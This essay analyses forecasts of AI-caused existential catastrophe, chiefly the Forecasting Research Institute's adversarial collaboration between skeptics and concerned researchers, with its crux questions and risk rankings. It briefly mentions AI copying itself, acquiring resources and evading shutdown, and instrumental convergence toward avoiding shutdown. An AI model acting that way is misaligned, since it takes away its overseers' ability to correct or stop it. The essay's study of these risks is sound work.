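Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics and worried researchers together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration," in which opponents try to understand each other and agree on evidence that would change their minds.

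In the tournament, each of the 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates for this group. Because the organizers recruited people who disagreed, the study can measure whether such a gap closes, but not how common either view is.

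Everyone defined an existential catastrophe in the same way, as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. This is narrower than Ord's definition because it leaves out a permanent AI takeover that most people survive in prosperity.

The skeptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. They and the concerned participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, members of the two groups also met in pairs by video, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

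| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 250 times the skeptics' median to 167 times. The debate contributed little even to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

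At the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments, and the summaries largely matched what the other side had written. Ignorance of the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for this gap. Haste and different definitions are also poor explanations.

Carelessness may still explain some of the spread in the tournament, where one participant recalled people who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Serious forecasters' estimates can also be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters how likely a later catastrophe would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, well above its usual estimate, but fell below that estimate, to 17%, when the group spent about an hour on the question.

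### Two camps or many views

One concerned participant thought that skeptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires four steps, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival requires four successes, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although neither 20% nor 95% looks extreme.

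The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. Concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no past example. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. A third pointed out that the groups differ in their general trust in theory only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, which researchers could test.

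The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that AI experts broadly split between seeing AI as a tool people can control and seeing it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. Unfamiliarity may therefore contribute to disagreement among AI experts in general, but the skeptics in the institute's study knew about instrumental convergence and still gave low estimates of the risk.

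In the institute's study, the two groups' final answers nearly met, even though the organizers had tried to recruit from opposite ends of the scale. The highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The skeptics' answers alone differed by a factor of more than 10,000. People in the same group often disagreed about whether a given event would be good or bad news. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that they were probably measuring many views of AI risk instead of two.

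### Looking for a question that would change minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each event, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. These are some of the medians:

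| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
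| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to aligning AI | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The event in the first row did most to bring the groups together. A skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers reported these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael's figure would rise much more than Blake's. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of such a report, so the expected gap is

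0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

That is only one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. They did not ask what would happen if several of these events occurred together, so events before 2030 could explain more than 5% of the disagreement.

The reduction comes mainly from the chance that testers find nothing, which would make concerned people a little less worried. The skeptics would raise their median tenfold if testers did report these abilities, but they thought this very unlikely. Their small expected change does not show that they are stubborn, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. Ten percent of 1% is 0.1%.

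Of the events that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. If the named safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared. But participants might also just follow their peers, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

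Concerned participants thought the risk from AI would be much higher if there were a long war between major powers. This complicates any ranking, because preventing such a war might reduce the risk from AI as well as the risk from nuclear weapons.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were proportionally much closer for outcomes less extreme than the end of civilization. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%. The concerned median was therefore 32 times the skeptics', compared with 167 times for an existential catastrophe.

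At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about six bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Three were forms of extinction caused by AI. The others were a halving of the population and two routes to very low human well-being.

| At least one of the six outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
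| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% risk for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median answer to a separate question.) The two groups therefore disagree much more about when AI might do great harm than about whether it ever will.

The skeptics' figure for the period before 2100 is 63 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe. Two skeptics with identical beliefs could therefore give very different answers to a survey that defines "catastrophe" vaguely. Different readings of the question cannot explain the gap in this study, but they could explain much of the spread in other studies.

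The skeptics also expected AI to become powerful. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. But the skeptics expected the last few percent of tasks, and physical work, to limit AI for a long time. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

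Nobody asked these 22 people about the risks of nuclear war or pandemics over the same thousand years, so we can't tell from their agreement whether AI would still rank first.

### If general AI arrives by 2070

The tournament's organizers tested the role of AI progress more directly. In the survey after the tournament, they asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or a change of similar size. In another version, participants had to suppose that world output had grown by more than 15% in a single year. The answers came from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts:

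| Extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| By 2100, if explosive growth occurs by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| By 2200, if explosive growth occurs by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |

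The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's main results because they include only people who answered the later survey.

Supposing that general AI arrives by 2070 closes about 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gap nearly triples. If all the extinction risk from AI by 2100 comes from general AI that arrives by 2070, then

risk = chance that general AI arrives × chance of extinction if it does.

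The medians then imply a chance of arrival of 22.5% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The experts' risk estimate is 8.9 times the superforecasters' because they think arrival is 1.5 times as likely and extinction after arrival six times as likely. On these figures, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous general AI would be. When both groups are asked to suppose explosive growth instead, the logarithmic gap between their risk estimates halves, so the result depends a lot on which kind of progress people are asked to imagine.

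A more serious problem is that the question about general AI asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. The medians, 1% and 6%, are the same as the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause. Participants may have repeated their overall estimates, in which case supposing general AI did not change their answers. Asking about extinction from AI both times would settle this.

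Even if people agreed about AI progress, they might still disagree about risk. In the institute's later study, the median estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower and four saw no difference. Some thought the growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean more dangerous systems were coming.

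The progress people expect clearly affects their individual risk estimates, since LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe much more likely under rapid progress than under slow progress. But differences in expected progress don't seem to be the main reason skeptics and worried specialists disagree.

### Fear of AI and fear of asteroids

The tournament's participants tended to rate all the human-made risks high or all of them low. This could be reasonable, because AI might help people make bioweapons or start wars. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) therefore looked at dangers that AI can hardly influence. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that asteroids, supervolcanoes or similar natural causes would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%.

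Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, takes this as evidence that the specialists are too pessimistic, arguing that people who overrate catastrophes have a reason to become experts on them, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic will get questions wrong and learn from it. But Clancy's comparison sorts people by how much they worry about AI, and the specialists and superforecasters had about the same median estimate for extinction from natural causes. The correlation is therefore better evidence about individuals than about the two groups.

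Clancy also cites futurists' and biosecurity experts' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one occurred. This is weak evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic, because if attacks happen independently and the true average is 2.75, there is still about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

General pessimism need not change how risks rank. Suppose each person's estimate for a danger is m × r, where r depends only on the danger and m only on the person's pessimism. If one person puts AI at 0.4% and nuclear war at 0.08%, someone 14 times as pessimistic puts them at 5.6% and 1.12%. Both rate AI five times as likely as nuclear war, because m cancels out of the ratio. The mean, the median and other ordinary averages also keep the same order, as long as no estimate comes close to 100%.

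Pessimism can change the order of the risks if it raises estimates more where evidence is thin. A calm person might put AI at 0.05% and nuclear war at 0.1%. A more pessimistic person, with some history to go on for nuclear war and none for AI, might give a figure five times higher for nuclear war (0.5%) and 50 times higher for AI (2.5%), which puts AI first.

The tournament has examples of both patterns. For extinction by 2100, specialists' estimates were higher than superforecasters' by about the same factor for AI and nuclear weapons, so both groups ranked the two risks in the same order. For 2030, that factor was ten times larger for AI than for nuclear weapons, so superforecasters put nuclear weapons clearly ahead while specialists had the two tied.

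### What the disagreement means for AI's place

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use, and the institute's study strengthens their case. If the forecasters had solid evidence, eight weeks of argument should have brought their estimates closer together. The two final medians were 0.12% and 20%, so at least one must differ from the best-supported figure by a factor of about 13 or more.

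Some respondents may have had no estimate until they were asked for one, in which case a survey would record numbers they invented to answer the question. In the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one contributor doubts that most machine learning researchers have any belief resembling a probability of AI catastrophe. They may set the idea aside for lack of evidence.

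Karger replied, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that spends more on preventing nuclear war than on AI safety has already made some judgment about the two risks. Some decisions also don't need an exact figure. One skeptic in the institute's study thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance.

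Errors this large don't necessarily affect AI's rank. Both groups' estimates would put AI first if the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined the same way, were 0.05%.

Others see wide disagreement as a reason for more concern, for the same reason that favors the ordinary mean over the median. Someone who is 90% sure that the skeptics are right, and gives the remaining 10% to the concerned group, should put the risk at about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the skeptics' figure. To lower that estimate to 0.5%, the person would have to give the concerned group less than a 2% chance of being right. Few people could honestly be that sure after reading arguments that neither side could refute.

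A fair ranking has to treat the other risks in the same way. Clancy gives the superforecasters roughly a three in four chance of being right about biological risks, with the rest going to the specialists. Applying that weight, and an equal split, to the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 gives:

| Weight on specialists | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
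| 25% | 1.0% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.31% | 0.51% |

AI stays first however the weight is split between superforecasters and specialists, but its lead over pathogens shrinks from a factor of more than 30 to about three as specialists get more weight. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 84 for pathogens, far more than for AI. Pathogens therefore rise most, and they pass nuclear weapons to take second place once specialists get more than about 12% of the weight. That change is tentative because the specialists' figure for pathogens comes from only seven biorisk experts.

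The argument also has the awkward consequence that a danger could rise in the ranking because it attracts confident pessimists. If someone claims that a danger is nearly certain to kill everyone, and others give that claim a 1% chance of being right, the claim adds about one percentage point to their estimate of the danger.

A third position is that AI's first place is provisional. A reader of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* says that the risks we have the least information about will tend to have larger estimates. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar technologies, one of which has a 10% chance of ending humanity while the other nine are harmless. Before anyone studies them, each deserves an estimate of 1%. Afterward, nine fall to zero and one rises to 10%. An unstudied technology would thus rank above nine in ten of the studied ones. Further study of any one technology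 would most likely lower its estimate, but because there is a small chance of a much larger increase, the expected change is zero.

This argument doesn't apply to people who think the existing case for AI risk is close to decisive. For everyone else, it is a good reason to expect the estimate of AI risk to move more than the estimate for nuclear war, probably downward. But it doesn't justify lowering the AI estimate now, because the 1% already allows for the nine harmless cases.

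The last of the three positions best fits the evidence on ranking. The disagreement makes AI's margin over other risks very uncertain, but it is not by itself a reason to rank another extinction risk first.

AI's rank may also be slow to change. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk from AI five times as high as the risk from nuclear weapons, and none of the events that the institute asked about would cut the skeptics' median by more than half. Of those events, an agreed theoretical solution to aligning AI would reassure the concerned group most, but their median would still be 2%, more than three times the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons.
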